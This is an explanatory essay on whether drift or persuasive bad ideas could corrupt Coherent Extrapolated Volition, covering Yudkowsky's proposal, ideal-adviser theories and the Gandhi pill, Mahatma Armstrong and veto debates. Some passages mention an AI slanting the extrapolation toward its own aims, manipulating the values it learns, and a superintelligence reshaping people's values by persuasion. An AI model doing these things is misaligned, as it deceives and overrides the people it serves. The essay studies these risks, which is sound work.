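# Can harmful ideas or drifting values corrupt Coherent Extrapolated Volition?

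## What is Coherent Extrapolated Volition, and what would count as corrupting it?

Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV) is a proposed goal for a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human at almost everything. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk then at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), published it in 2004. An AI with this goal would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, had thought longer, were more like the people they hope to be, and had developed further together. It would then act on what those imagined people agree on.

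The proposal grew out of a worry about locking present-day morality into a machine that nobody can later overrule. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) pointed out that segregated buses were within living memory, and he expected later generations to view some ordinary practice of today as people now view slavery. Programmers who wrote their own moral code into a superintelligence would also write in their blind spots. He later made the same point in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, by supposing that the ancient Greeks had built such a machine and told it to pursue glorious death in battle. They would have done better to give it some method for finding out how their views would improve.

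Yudkowsky offers CEV as such a method. It relies on predicting how minds would change, but minds can change for the worse through bad arguments, flattering ideas or accident. If the extrapolation included such changes, the AI would pursue a corrupted goal.

### Volition and decision

Yudkowsky explains volition with an example. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, A or B. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for box A, but his volition is for box B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was. A friend who knew and still gave him box A would be doing what Fred asked without helping him.

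We can describe what went wrong in several ways. Fred would be disappointed on opening box A. He would predictably look back and wish he had picked box B. He wanted the box with the diamond all along, and would have chosen B had he known the diamond was there. These descriptions are equivalent in this example, but they can differ once the imagined Fred changes more deeply. If he had somehow stopped caring about diamonds, he would open box A and feel no regret, but it is far from clear that giving him box A would have helped the original Fred.

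Yudkowsky then considers a harder case, in which Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI and is asked what the code of a friendly AI should look like. Fred would need years of teaching, and he would have to answer moral questions that he cannot yet pose. Versions of Fred who lived through those years under slightly different circumstances would probably design different AIs, and today's Fred might not recognise any of them. But he still has some relevant wishes. For example, he would not want a machine that covered the solar system in paperclips, even though he does not know what a paperclip is.

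Yudkowsky calls the procedure that leads from the present Fred to the answer a "dynamic". He warns that the name guarantees nothing about the procedure, since a program that replaces Fred with a potted plant and reads the answer from its waving leaves could have the same name.

### The clauses of the definition

The 2004 definition has eight clauses. Four describe changes to the people, two restrict what the AI may act on, and the last two give the extrapolated people a say over the procedure.

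The example of the boxes illustrates "knew more." "Thought faster" also covers thinking longer and more cleverly. For example, someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks would see a simpler way after another week's thought and prefer it.

The clause "were more the people we wished we were" goes further, because it changes motives as well as beliefs. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and says his reason is that Steve hurts people. Inspecting Fred's mind shows that he hates Steve and that the stated reason is a rationalisation. It also shows that Fred thinks hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to become someone who hates nobody, a hope that would grow stronger over the years. If he hated less, he would look back on the plan with horror. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. This lets one of Fred's desires overrule another,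 so the procedure has to identify correctly which of them represents his volition.

The fourth clause is "had grown up farther together". People form their values by living and arguing with others, so a model of someone who made every decision alone in a padded cell would be a poor guide to what that person would come to want. The AI therefore has to model human contact too, which could spread harmful values as well as kindness.

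When a reader asked how anyone could compute this, Yudkowsky described an ideal version that would add new knowledge to a person's mind, have the person think for a year, or see what opinions they would hold after fifty more years of growing up. The AI would only approximate the outcome, estimating a range of possibilities for a whole population. There need not be a definite answer for any particular individual.

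The next two clauses, "converges rather than diverges" and "cohere rather than interfere", concern agreement. The AI can act where the extrapolation converges, but it should leave options open where humanity's future depends on choices that people have yet to make. Whether wishes cohere depends on how strong they are as well as how many people hold them, so a weak, confused preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. The wiki of the forum LessWrong quotes Yudkowsky's explanation that the word "coherent" limits the AI to matters on which people agree, and doesn't predict that they will. On Arbital, he gives the example that nearly everyone would want not to end up as paperclips, so the AI should prevent that, but people don't agree in the same way about pizza toppings, so it should leave those alone.

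The phrase "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" means that Fred has a say in which of his desires the procedure counts, and "interpreted as we wish that interpreted" means that the procedure can rewrite or replace itself.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky proposed three measures of how far to trust an extrapolated wish, and called them ad hoc. Spread is how unpredictable or random the wish is. One example is a person who, on the best forecast, has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when a person would refuse the banana if offered it and complain indignantly if not. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the present person, and how firm the steps leading to it were. Fred would agree about box B as soon as someone told him, so the distance is short. The most distant wishes are those the present person could not understand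 at all.

Yudkowsky thinks that in everyday life people should extrapolate each other's wishes only over short distances, because their guesses about what a friend "really" wants are unreliable and they are too fond of interfering in others' lives for their own good. He would let an AI extrapolate further, provided that as distance, spread and muddle grow, the extrapolated wish quickly loses its power to make things happen and only slowly loses its power to prevent them. For example, an 80% chance that humanity's remote future selves would prize cheesecake, for reasons nobody can now follow, would not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but it would be a fair reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake there is. When spread and muddle grow too large, the AI must suspend the problem, call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

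Spread, muddle and distance don't measure whether a change was for the better. If a population had moved confidently and unanimously to a bad idea, there would be little spread and little muddle. Distance might reveal the error if people today would balk at the idea. But distance is short whenever people would readily agree after hearing the explanation, so it would be short for a persuasive bad idea too.

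### The initial dynamic

The programmers write only the first extrapolation procedure, which Yudkowsky calls the initial dynamic. It has to work well enough to determine what code humanity would want to run. The answer might be a better method of extrapolation, a constitution, or something that is not an AI at all. Yudkowsky says the purpose of CEV is to ask what solution people want, rather than to be the solution.

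The reason is that programmers make mistakes, and a procedure that can replace itself gives humanity a way to undo them. The same reasoning explains some of his design choices, such as extrapolating humanity collectively. A collective could decide to give each person a separate extrapolation, but separate extrapolations would have no way to redesign the rules between them.

A procedure that replaces itself still needs a starting point. Defining wisdom as whatever a wiser version of oneself would call wisdom is circular. Yudkowsky avoids this by working in steps. He asks what a person would mean by "wisdom" after learning more and thinking faster, puts the same question to the resulting person, and keeps track of the growing distance from the original person. Because each step starts from the one before, moral insight could build up, but an early error could also be carried forward.

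The power to rewrite carries another risk, which Yudkowsky partly acknowledges. Shortly after drafting the essay, he decided that his rules about coherence and influence might not belong in the initial dynamic, because a requirement to compromise is very hard to remove if people must first compromise on removing it. Those rules include the precaution that makes it easier to prevent things than to bring them about. On his revised view, that precaution might be missing when the extrapolated population writes the successor, its most consequential act. He also guesses that the successor might contain a bill of rights that permanently binds every later system. If the people who wrote it had gone astray by then, their mistake would be permanent too.

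### What Yudkowsky claims for it now

Yudkowsky's later account on Arbital is more cautious about when to use CEV. He calls it the ideal use of a superintelligence if its builders are extremely confident that they can align it on a complicated target, but a bad choice for the first such machine. He thinks the first should be a "Task AGI", a generally capable AI that removes the immediate danger by doing some limited job. Everyone involved would have agreed to attempt CEV next. He also notes that terms such as "know more" are complicated and already contain value judgements, so the builders would first need an AI that could learn what they mean by them.

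He also restates the changes to the individual: more knowledge, more consideration of arguments and their validity, and more self-understanding and self-control. Neither that list nor his short summary of CEV for humanity as a whole includes growing up together. Leaving it out removes one obvious way for a catchy idea to enter the extrapolation, but another remains, because a mind that considers every argument will also meet misleading ones. In a 2023 note conceding a point to the critic Thomas Cederborg, Yudkowsky added that CEV was probably a bad thing for humans of ordinary intelligence to attempt, however long they deliberated.

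Yudkowsky has not given up on CEV. He and Nate Soares discuss it under the heading *Aligned to whom?* in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They call it "our own stab" at the question of whose values an AI should serve. They would extrapolate the volition of all living humans, because that is the obvious group for people who disagree to settle on, and they want the AI to solve enough problems to avoid catastrophe without trying to solve them all. They also call the topic a distraction for now, because nobody can yet aim an AI at any chosen goal.

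### What corruption would mean

Value drift is a change in what someone ultimately wants that is not an improvement by the standard in use. People disagree about which standard to use, so the same change can look like growth to one observer and drift to another. Yudkowsky writes on Arbital that "not every change is an improvement", arguing against the suggestion that an AI should predict what civilisation will think in a thousand years and act on that. By then, he says, everyone might have accidentally blissed themselves out while modifying their own brains. He proposes specifying which kinds of change count as progress, such as those that come from learning facts.

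A meme is an idea or practice that people copy from one another, and some memes outlast their rivals merely because they spread better. Memetic manipulation is a change in values that happens because an idea persuades or spreads well, whether or not it is true or good for the people who hold it. This can happen without anyone intending it, as when a creed that threatens doubters with punishment displaces a gentler one. Drift and manipulation overlap, but either can occur without the other. No meme caused the drift of the people who blissed themselves out, and an idea that spread only because it was catchy might happen to leave its holders better off.

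Harmful ideas or drifting values could enter CEV at three places. One is the people whom the AI extrapolates. The procedure starts from their minds as they are when the AI models them, so if years of propaganda had taught Fred to despise diamonds, it would start from a Fred who despises them. Better information might change his mind if his dislike rests on a false belief, but it would have less effect if despising diamonds had become part of the person he wishes to be. Changing which people the AI extrapolates would also change the starting point.

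Bad starting values are not always a sign of corruption, however. Yudkowsky calls it "a real possibility" under CEV that only 20% of humanity cares about kindness and that the other 80% would vote to let anyone create and torture conscious beings. In that case, the result would accurately reflect humanity's volition. Calling it corrupt requires a standard from outside that volition, and Yudkowsky thinks programmers who built in such a standard would be taking over the world.

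The second place is the imagined development, which can go wrong even if the real Fred is sound. The modelled Fred may find a wrong argument irresistible, or come to want to be someone the real Fred would loathe, and everything after that builds on it. The model can also be at fault. Yudkowsky worries that forbidding the AI to run simulations detailed enough to be conscious, which seems a decent rule, might systematically bias its predictions. Everyone would live with the results of such errors, even if no real person had changed their mind.

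Corruption can also happen when the result is interpreted. Even if the extrapolation goes well and produces a range of views among billions of modelled people, the rule that turns those views into action can distort them. Yudkowsky says coherence rises when people hold a wish with stronger emotion or a more settled philosophy, which would favour both the thoughtful and the fanatical. He also considers having a person, the Last Judge, inspect the outcome and give a yes-or-no verdict, but any person who inspects it could misread it.

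Corrupting CEV differs from the failure that Yudkowsky considered far more likely in 2004, an AI that never pursues its intended goal. His example is an AI that learns from the task of making humans smile and goes on to tile the solar system with tiny smiley faces. That is an engineering failure and doesn't involve anyone's values drifting. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer similarly separates the difficulty of giving a superintelligence sensible instructions from the question of whether it would want to follow them. Corruption of CEV is a problem with the instructions, where the initial dynamic, in Yudkowsky's phrase, "works as designed, but not as planned".

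An AI's own values can also drift. In the blog post *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky asks for a guarantee that they stay fixed through a billion successive changes to the AI's code. That guarantee would not fix a corrupted extrapolation, because the AI would keep acting on the wrong result. Both failures could occur together if an AI with its own aims slanted the extrapolation to suit them. A better definition of volition would not prevent this, and from outside the result could look just like drift.

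## What separates moral growth from value drift?

If an AI had extrapolated humanity in 1750 and left everyone's values as it found them, it might have preserved slavery forever. CEV therefore has to let values change, sometimes drastically. But values can also change drastically without improving. Someone might stop caring about prisoners because their new friends find the subject embarrassing, or grow callous after a brain injury. These people may be content with how they changed, as a former defender of slavery may be glad he changed his mind, so the changed person's approval alone can't distinguish growth from drift.

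People who write about value drift disagree about what it is. *Is value drift net-positive, net-negative, or neither?*, an undergraduate's question on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts a broad definition, on which any change in values is drift, with a narrow one, on which drift means becoming less motivated to help others. On the broad definition, turning against slavery was drift. Drift sounds bad on the narrow definition only if we assume that helping others is the standard, but CEV is supposed to find out what people would value without assuming the answer.

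Every value has causes, including any worth keeping, so we can't decide which values to give up by showing that they have causes. Some people nevertheless argue that there is no reason to resist drift, because our values come from our upbringing and surroundings, we would hold others if our lives had gone differently, and wanting to keep the present set is mere attachment. If this argument worked, it would count against opposing torture as much as against preferring one football team to another. It also contains a value judgement. As a participant in the LessWrong discussion *Value Deathism* pointed out, calling gradual drift "business as usual" judges it just as much as calling it "not ok" does.

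### Yudkowsky's test

On Arbital, Yudkowsky counts a shift in someone's moral beliefs as progress if more facts, more arguments or better self-knowledge would predictably produce it. These are the same changes he wants to make to each individual in the extrapolation. He wants a description of the direction of progress that people could accept before they know where it leads, so he rejects the test of change towards liberal democratic values, which presumes that we already know the destination.

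Yudkowsky gives two examples. A man wants revenge on the Capulet family, but a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations persuades him to drop it. Another man campaigns to outlaw green shoes and believes he does so out of the goodness of his heart. If he could see a printout of his emotions, he would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and he would change his mind. Yudkowsky does not need to settle in advance whether revenge is wrong or whether green shoes should be legal.

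The test works well for slavery. Many of its defenders believed falsehoods about the people they enslaved, avoided the arguments against it, and had a financial interest in it that they preferred not to examine. Learning the facts, facing the arguments, and examining that interest would plausibly have changed many of their minds. The test also excludes the brain injury, because the injured person became callous without learning anything.

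Yudkowsky also starts from the present person's standpoint, both in his 2004 account of wisdom and in the theory of ethics that he summarises on Arbital. According to that theory, when someone calls something right, the word refers to what their extrapolated volition at that time would favour, and it keeps that meaning even if their brain later changes. Suppose somebody puts a drug in the water supply that makes everyone enjoy murder. The people who drink it will approve of murder, but murder will still be wrong in our present sense of the word. They learned nothing from the drug, so we have no reason to defer to them.

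It is harder to say what counts as learning when a person's whole life changes. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* compares a hunter-gatherer, who cares about hunting well and becoming chief, with a computer scientist who wonders whether a large random board in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, could end up completely blank. Before the hunter-gatherer could care about this question, he would have to learn a great deal and probably spend years among people who find it interesting. In those years he might lose interest in hunting, even though nothing he learned had shown that hunting was worthless. Under Yudkowsky's test, the change seems to count as progress because he learned so much, but the original hunter might say that he had simply lost something.

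Arguments leave a similar gap. Yudkowsky wants the extrapolated person to assess whether arguments are valid, which should exclude those that merely persuade. But moral arguments rarely come with proofs, and the person must judge them with the same mind they might mislead. Yudkowsky also concedes that giving someone more self-control would require knowing which parts of a person should control which others. The man who hates green shoes could use his new self-control to restrain his bitterness or to suppress the sympathy that had kept it in check.

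### Ideal advisers

Philosophers were discussing an idea similar to CEV before Yudkowsky proposed it. In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton suggested that what is good for a person is what a fully informed and rational version of them would want them to want. He imagined a traveller called Lonnie, who feels ill and longs for milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A better-informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids. Like the example of Fred and the two boxes, this is persuasive because Lonnie wants to feel better all along and is only wrong about how.

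David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), doubted that anyone could be as well informed as full-information theories require. To advise someone on how to live, the adviser would have to know what each possible life is like from the inside. But an adviser who remembers cities can't experience the life of a hunter-gatherer who has never imagined one. We could wipe her memory before each life and restore all the memories at the end. She would then have to compare lives she had experienced as very different people, and it isn't clear that she could still appreciate what each had been like. Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), added that anyone able to absorb all this would have a different character from the original person, who could reasonably ask why the adviser's opinion should settle anything.

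Sobel also worried that such an adviser might see the original person's life as we would see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that they would be better off dead. A reader on Arbital suggested giving the adviser only the knowledge and skills that the original person could acquire with enough time and resources. The adviser would then regard the original person as misinformed rather than hopeless, and would know how to improve their situation. This restriction is sensible but hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's summary on the same page, in which the extrapolated people know everything the AI knows and think as fast as it does.

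In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asked the more basic question of why a better-informed person's wishes should count for more than the actual person's. We normally trust well-informed people because good information helps them find out something that is true whatever they think. For example, if people disagree about what a distant clock shows, we ask someone with good eyesight to stand close to it. But if being good for Lonnie just means being what the better-informed Lonnie would want for him, there is no separate fact for the better-informed Lonnie to find out. Enoch therefore thought these theories need another reason for preferring the better-informed person's wishes.

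Yudkowsky can reply that people already care about being informed. Fred wants the diamond, so he has his own reason to defer to a Fred who knows where it is. This reply works well when only a person's beliefs improve. It is weaker when their aims change, because the present Fred may have no wish that clearly favours one possible future self over another. Joe Carlsmith discusses this problem in *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021). Different ways of idealising a person can lead to different values, and there may be nothing about the person that makes one of them correct. Carlsmith suggests that people may sometimes have to decide what to be guided by, because there may be no answer to discover.

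These objections are less serious for CEV than for a theory that has to say what is good for each person in every respect, because CEV acts only where most extrapolated people agree. Under almost any way of idealising people, for example, they would still not want to become paperclips. But slavery in 1750 was a contested moral question, and rejecting it required people to change their aims as well as their beliefs. CEV would need to get such questions right to improve much on its builders' own morality.

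### Arguments from evolution

Evolutionary debunking arguments are a good test for Yudkowsky's account of progress, because they combine new facts, new arguments and self-knowledge. They use the evolutionary origin of people's values to cast doubt on those values. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) illustrates them with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. According to a debunking argument, natural selection is like the pill, because it shaped some of our values and favours whatever helps organisms reproduce, whether or not it is morally true. The argument's conclusion is that we aren't justified in holding those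 values.

Some of these arguments are narrow. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer use one against egoism, while exempting universal benevolence, and François Jaquet uses one against favouring our own species. Others, such as Joyce's and Sharon Street's, apply to moral values in general. If people accepted the most ambitious version, on which all our values are mistaken beyond repair, there would be no values left to extrapolate from. Dale and Saad think the broadest arguments are arguably the least plausible, because it may be more reasonable to reject such an argument than to give up most of what we believe.

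Dale and Saad show why debunking arguments may affect CEV even though it starts from people's own wishes and doesn't claim to track moral facts that hold regardless of what anyone thinks. Suppose that the moral truth is whatever a person would settle on with full information, and that someone believes wasting food is always wrong. If full information includes an evolutionary explanation that would lead them to drop the belief, then evidence for the explanation is also evidence against the belief. Similarly, debunking arguments will influence the result of extrapolation if the people whose wishes the AI extrapolates would want to take the origins of their values into account, or would defer to experts who do.

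Whether that influence is growth depends on whether the arguments are sound, and philosophers disagree about that. Someone who learns that his distrust of foreigners comes from a tribal instinct might be right to discard that distrust. But the same instinct may produce his special concern for his family. Dale and Saad describe an AI that correctly learns to reject favouritism towards its makers' species, but then also discards warranted beliefs about the importance of friends and family. They add that a system with some freedom in how it responds might handle any single debunking argument acceptably and still go wrong over a series of them. They are discussing an AI's own values, but a modelled person who reads one such argument after another could go wrong in the same way.

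Dale and Saad conclude that an AI should err on the side of changing its values too little in response to these arguments. Responding badly to them could make almost any powerful AI dangerous, while responding well wouldn't make a dangerous AI safe. Dale and Saad compare civilisation to a child with a long life ahead, who can recover from many mistakes but mustn't adopt a goal that would destroy the rest of that life.

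To put this caution into practice, Dale and Saad propose a parliament of AIs with different outlooks, which can act only when a majority, or even all, of its members agree. They suggest testing the idea with three copies of a language model, acting as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a defender of common-sense morality. The experimenters would show each copy fabricated evidence that natural selection gave humans the belief that early death is bad, then have the three vote on killing a person in return for a slightly larger budget. A single vote against would prevent it. Dale and Saad hope that different arguments will mislead different members, so that when the parliament fails, it usually does so by doing nothing. They acknowledge that members who debate each other might all fall for the same argument, and that doing nothing isn't always safe. If the parliament had been deciding whether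 to abolish slavery, doing nothing would have left people enslaved.

### Gandhi's pills

It is hard to say in general which changes are improvements, so one option is to let people judge each change for themselves. Each version of a person would have to approve the next before the AI could continue. Nobody would have to evaluate a distant future self they couldn't understand, only a version slightly different from themselves.

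A thought experiment that was popular on LessWrong shows why this seems safe. Someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to murder people. He refuses because he doesn't want anyone to die and knows that people would die if he took it. He would enjoy murder afterwards, but that doesn't change his decision because he is deciding with his present values.

In *Schelling Fences on Slippery Slopes* (2012), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander changed the story so that Gandhi can get a million dollars for taking a pill that reduces his reluctance to murder by 1%. With 99% of his reluctance left, he would still be very unlikely to kill anybody, and the money could save lives, so he accepts. He then gets the same offer again. The original Gandhi might want to stop after five pills, but the man deciding about the sixth has only 95% of Gandhi's reluctance, and if every version is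 comfortable with being five points worse, he will happily go down to 90%. Eventually he is killing people in the streets, although each version sincerely approved of the next. Alexander's solution is for the original Gandhi to set a limit in advance and bind himself to it, for example by arranging a heavy penalty for taking a sixth pill.

The pill story is a weaker objection to CEV than it may appear. The pills don't teach Gandhi anything, so Yudkowsky would exclude them from the extrapolation however much money Gandhi was offered to take them. A stronger objection would need a similar story in which every step looks like moral reflection.

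### Mahatma Armstrong

*Mahatma Armstrong* (2013), a LessWrong post subtitled "CEVed to death", tells a story about successive versions of its author, Stuart Armstrong, who was a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Armstrong 1 wants to be more altruistic. Armstrong 2 makes himself impartial between all humans and starts to care more about animals. Armstrong 3 can't see why humans should matter more than animals, so he extends his altruism equally to all sentient creatures. Armstrong 4 notices that sentience has no clear boundary and extends his altruism to all living things. Armstrong 5 finds the boundary of life just as unclear and decides to value everything worthwhile, including art and beauty. Armstrong 6 can't say what makes a thing worthwhile, so he decides to value everything. Armstrong 7 is distressed to see animals eating each other and damaging rocks, and concludes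 that he ought to destroy all life so that the remaining objects can exist in peace.

The early steps in Armstrong's story resemble changes that many people regard as the best examples of moral progress. Alexander describes the same path in *A Series Of Unprincipled Exceptions* (2015), using Singer's image of a circle of concern that widens from oneself to friends and family, then to the community, to all humanity, and to animals. He also notices that each new group can be so large that its interests outweigh those of the earlier ones, as animals' interests might outweigh those of all humans if every animal counts. We therefore can't rule out Armstrong's story by forbidding people to widen their concern, because that would forbid much of what CEV is supposed to allow.

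Yudkowsky replied with an imaginary exchange in which he shows a young AI Armstrong's sequence as an example of how CEV should not work, and the AI asks him which step is the first forbidden one and what general rule forbids it. The other commenters disagreed about the answer. One chose the first step, because "more altruism" is too vague a wish to preserve anyone's values. Another chose the last, because it is plainly wrong while the others have reasons behind them. A third thought the mistake was to confuse caring more with caring about more kinds of thing, which needs a separate justification. For example, if the point of altruism is to reduce pain, it should extend to animals that feel pain but not to viruses or rocks.

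This last suggestion seems the most promising, because it distinguishes a step that has a reason from one that merely resembles the step before. We include animals because we learn that they suffer, and we learn nothing comparable about rocks. Several other commenters complained that Armstrong's later selves reason badly. A boundary can be vague without everything on both sides of it being equally valuable, and "value all worthwhile things" is circular. Since each self is supposed to be more intelligent than the last, they thought the selves in a real extrapolation would notice these errors.

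Armstrong can accept most of this. He didn't claim that his own values would change this way, and he told one commenter that the example was "purely illustrative of the general idea". He argues that he might trust the person he wants to be to act well, without trusting that person to want to become the right sort of person. If he learned that wanting to be more altruistic led to Armstrong 7, he would take that as a reason to change what he wanted to become. A later commenter on *Mahatma Armstrong* compared the story with reflective equilibrium, the philosophical method of adjusting principles and particular judgements until they fit together. In the story, Armstrong's wish to be more altruistic always overrides his ordinary attachments. If he could revise either one to fit the other, his values would probably change less, though they could still become bad.

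Small changes in moral views could add up quickly. Suppose that each version of a person keeps 95% of the previous version's moral verdicts, and that every verdict is equally likely to change at each step, regardless of earlier changes. After n steps, the proportion that has never changed is 0.95 to the power n, which is about 70% after seven steps and 8% after 50. If the verdicts are yes-or-no answers, some will change back, but after 50 steps the person will still agree with the original on only about 50% of questions, the rate expected by chance. To keep 80% of the verdicts unchanged for 50 steps, each version would have to keep more than 99.5% of the previous version's verdicts.

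This result depends mostly on the assumption that changes are independent. Real people hold some convictions far more firmly than others, so the same doubtful 5% might change repeatedly while the other 95% survived all 50 steps. The calculation also counts every change as a loss, even those that correct mistakes. It therefore can't show that CEV would go wrong, only that approval of each small step doesn't guarantee that the original person would approve of the result.

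### Where the process stops

Armstrong later argued more generally, in *Values determined by “stopping” properties* (2018), that the outcome of such a process depends more on its stopping condition than on its starting point. CEV, as he understands it, stops when the idealised person sees no further need to change. But people can meet that condition in bad ways. His examples include "lotus-eaters", who have pursued pleasure until they no longer want to wake from it, and "mindless outsourcers", computer copies of human minds that competition has driven to give up their own identities, so that nobody remains who could want anything different.

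He uses a two-player game to illustrate how far such a process can go. In a slightly tidied version, both players begin by naming the number 100, and either may change their number until neither wants to. Each player receives the lower of the two numbers in euros, and a player whose number is lower than the other's gets two euros more. At the start, both would receive 100. If one drops to 99, she gets 101 and her opponent gets 99. Her opponent can then raise his own payment to 100 by dropping to 98. They keep undercutting each other until one is at 0 and the other at 1, which leaves the first with two euros and the second with nothing. Every move raises the payment of the player who makes it, and with a larger starting number they would lose even more.

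In a comment under his 2013 post, Armstrong suggested counting an extrapolation's end points. If trillions of moral starting points all led to one of a thousand final positions, he said, the process must be flawed, because it would be deciding the outcome more than people's original values do. Another commenter disagreed, since good methods for solving problems often lead from many starting points to a few good solutions. That seems right, as millions of people can begin with different wrong answers to a sum and all arrive at the correct one. We can infer from a small number of end points that the process has a strong influence, but not whether that influence is good.

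Armstrong proposes three ways to restrain the process. The one he has favoured longest is to penalise values that end up too far from the starting point. The second is to prevent any agent involved in the extrapolation from rigging it. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) had already analysed this risk, which arises because an AI that is learning new values while acting on its current ones has a motive to manipulate what it learns. His solution there was an "indifferent" agent without that motive. But he says that preventing rigging is only a partial measure, because the values could still wander at random. The third is to restrict the methods of persuasion, for example to relaxed conversation, but he is doubtful about it. People can seldom change each other's deepest values in conversation, but a superintelligence might do it easily.

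Penalising distance requires a way to measure it. The researcher Kaj Sotala objected that distant values needn't be bad ones. He would be content if his descendants had no interest in nature, literature or democracy, so long as they were happy and didn't suffer much. In reply, Armstrong suggested measuring distance by what the original person stands to lose. If U stands for the original values and V for the new ones, then

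d(U, V) = E_U(U) − E_V(U).

The first term is how good the future would be, judged by U, if a powerful AI pursued U. The second is how good it would be, still judged by U, if the AI pursued V. Suppose U is Sotala's values and V is his descendants' values. If pursuing V would keep his descendants happy and free from suffering, then little is lost by U's standard and the distance is small.

This answers Sotala, but it can't separate growth from drift. A slaveholder would give a score of 100 to a future designed to satisfy his current values. He might give a score of 10 both to the future his reformed self would choose and to a future full of lotus-eaters. Both are at a distance of 90, so the penalty would discourage his reform as much as his ruin. Distance might still be useful as a warning that a great deal has changed, but someone would then have to look at what had changed and why.

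Armstrong thinks this is as it should be. He says that if the destination is good, we should be able to recognise now that it is at least acceptable, perhaps with some oddities. He dislikes the idea of setting off towards an unknown moral truth that we expect to find awful when we get there.

### Should the present self have a veto?

One way to act on Armstrong's view would be to give the present person a veto over the whole path. As a commenter on Armstrong's 2013 post described it, the AI would predict all the likely later changes before changing its model of someone's values, and it would refuse to make the first change if the present person found the outcome objectionable. This would protect Armstrong 1 from Armstrong 7, and it would protect Gandhi, because he would see the murders at the end of the series when he considered the first pill. But the commenter pointed out that committed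 racists would never accept a non-racist version of their values, even if it differed only because it had more information and fewer biases.

On Arbital, Yudkowsky imagines ancient Greeks with the same problem. They inspect the result of a CEV mechanism before putting it into effect, and are horrified to find no glorious deaths in it. If they vetoed it, they would lose most of the benefit of extrapolating their values.

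Lukas Gloor, another commenter, thought Armstrong 1 had no right to a veto. He imagined a white man in the 18th century who opposed rights for black people on the grounds that women would be next. The man would be right about where the argument led, but that wouldn't be an objection to it. Gloor agreed that Armstrong's sequence looked ridiculous, but blamed the bad reasoning at each step. He argued that someone who hasn't yet followed all the arguments isn't in a position to reject the conclusion, because his own values might have implications he would find even stranger.

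Gloor and Armstrong disagree mainly about how strongly a horrified reaction counts as evidence. The 18th-century man's horror was very weak evidence. But our horror at destroying all life seems to be strong evidence, and most of us would sooner conclude that a long argument contained a mistake than accept its conclusion. This is reasonable even if we can't find the mistake, since a chain of 50 plausible steps can go wrong in many places, though the 18th-century man could have defended his own reaction in the same way.

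A further proposal was for the AI to simulate a debate between Armstrong 1, the 18th-century man, and Armstrong 7, and to accept the later values only if Armstrong 1 ended up convinced. This is better than letting him veto those values on first sight, because it gives him a chance to learn why he is wrong. Another commenter asked whether hypnosis or clever manipulation would count as convincing him, and pointed out that the people of stage seven might consider hypnosis an ethical way to communicate with lesser minds. The proposer then ruled out any method that either side would regard as unfair if they had all the facts. But somebody would have to decide which facts were morally relevant, and an AI that already knew this would have little need for CEV. The proposer also conceded that some racists might remain unconvinced, and said that we would have to accept this.

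Other people compared Armstrong's worry with the way children might feel about growing up. Children who foresaw that they would come to care more about work and less about play might see this as a problem and try to prevent it. Most adults think the children would be wrong. Another commenter replied that the example is less clear than it looks, since many adults worry about money and jobs mainly to keep the comfortable life they enjoyed as children. On this view, they still want much the same things and have learned how to get them, so growing up is more like Fred's choice of box B than a change in his deepest values. Armstrong took the children's side seriously, and said that the Future of Humanity Institute had considered whether it would be permissible, or even required, to create "superbabies" with the intelligence of adults and the preferences of children.

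The commenter who described the veto proposed, as a compromise, a limit of two or three steps between a person and their extrapolated self. This would leave some room for growth without letting anyone drift as far as Armstrong 7. If each step keeps 95% of a person's verdicts, about 86% would survive three steps. But the limit does little unless the steps are also small, because a single step could include a whole religious conversion. And a racist in a deeply racist society might need more than three steps to change his mind.

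Another problem with the limit is that the commenter would let the extrapolated person raise or lower it later. People who started out badly could then keep improving, but the decision would be made by someone who has already changed, just as the man deciding whether to take the sixth pill has already taken five.

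## Would humanity reach the same values if the extrapolation were run twice?

A person whose values change step by step may end up with values they would have rejected at the start. They may also end up with quite different values depending on the order of the steps or accidents along the way, in which case the process is called path dependent. To test the extrapolation for this, we would compare runs that differ only in something that shouldn't matter, such as whether a modelled person slept well before an important conversation, because runs with identical inputs would give the same answer. If such a difference could change what humanity ends up wanting, the AI would be acting on values that depended on an accident.

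### Moods and the order of arguments

In his 2008 post *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky described a person's present values as an approximation to the values they would hold after hearing every argument, "to whatever extent such an extrapolation is coherent".

Marcello, a reader commenting on Yudkowsky's posts that year, saw no particular reason to expect extrapolated volition to be coherent. People hear arguments one at a time, and their mood at the time "could influence which of the arguments you came to trust". Suppose Fred first hears, and is convinced, that punishment is justified only when it deters crime. When someone later tells him that criminals deserve to suffer, he asks what good the suffering would do, and rejects the idea. If he had first heard that criminals deserve to suffer, on the day after a burglary, he might have accepted it and come to regard deterrence as a useful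 side effect, even though he would have heard the same two arguments. Giving him more time may not help, because he judges each new argument partly by the views he already holds.

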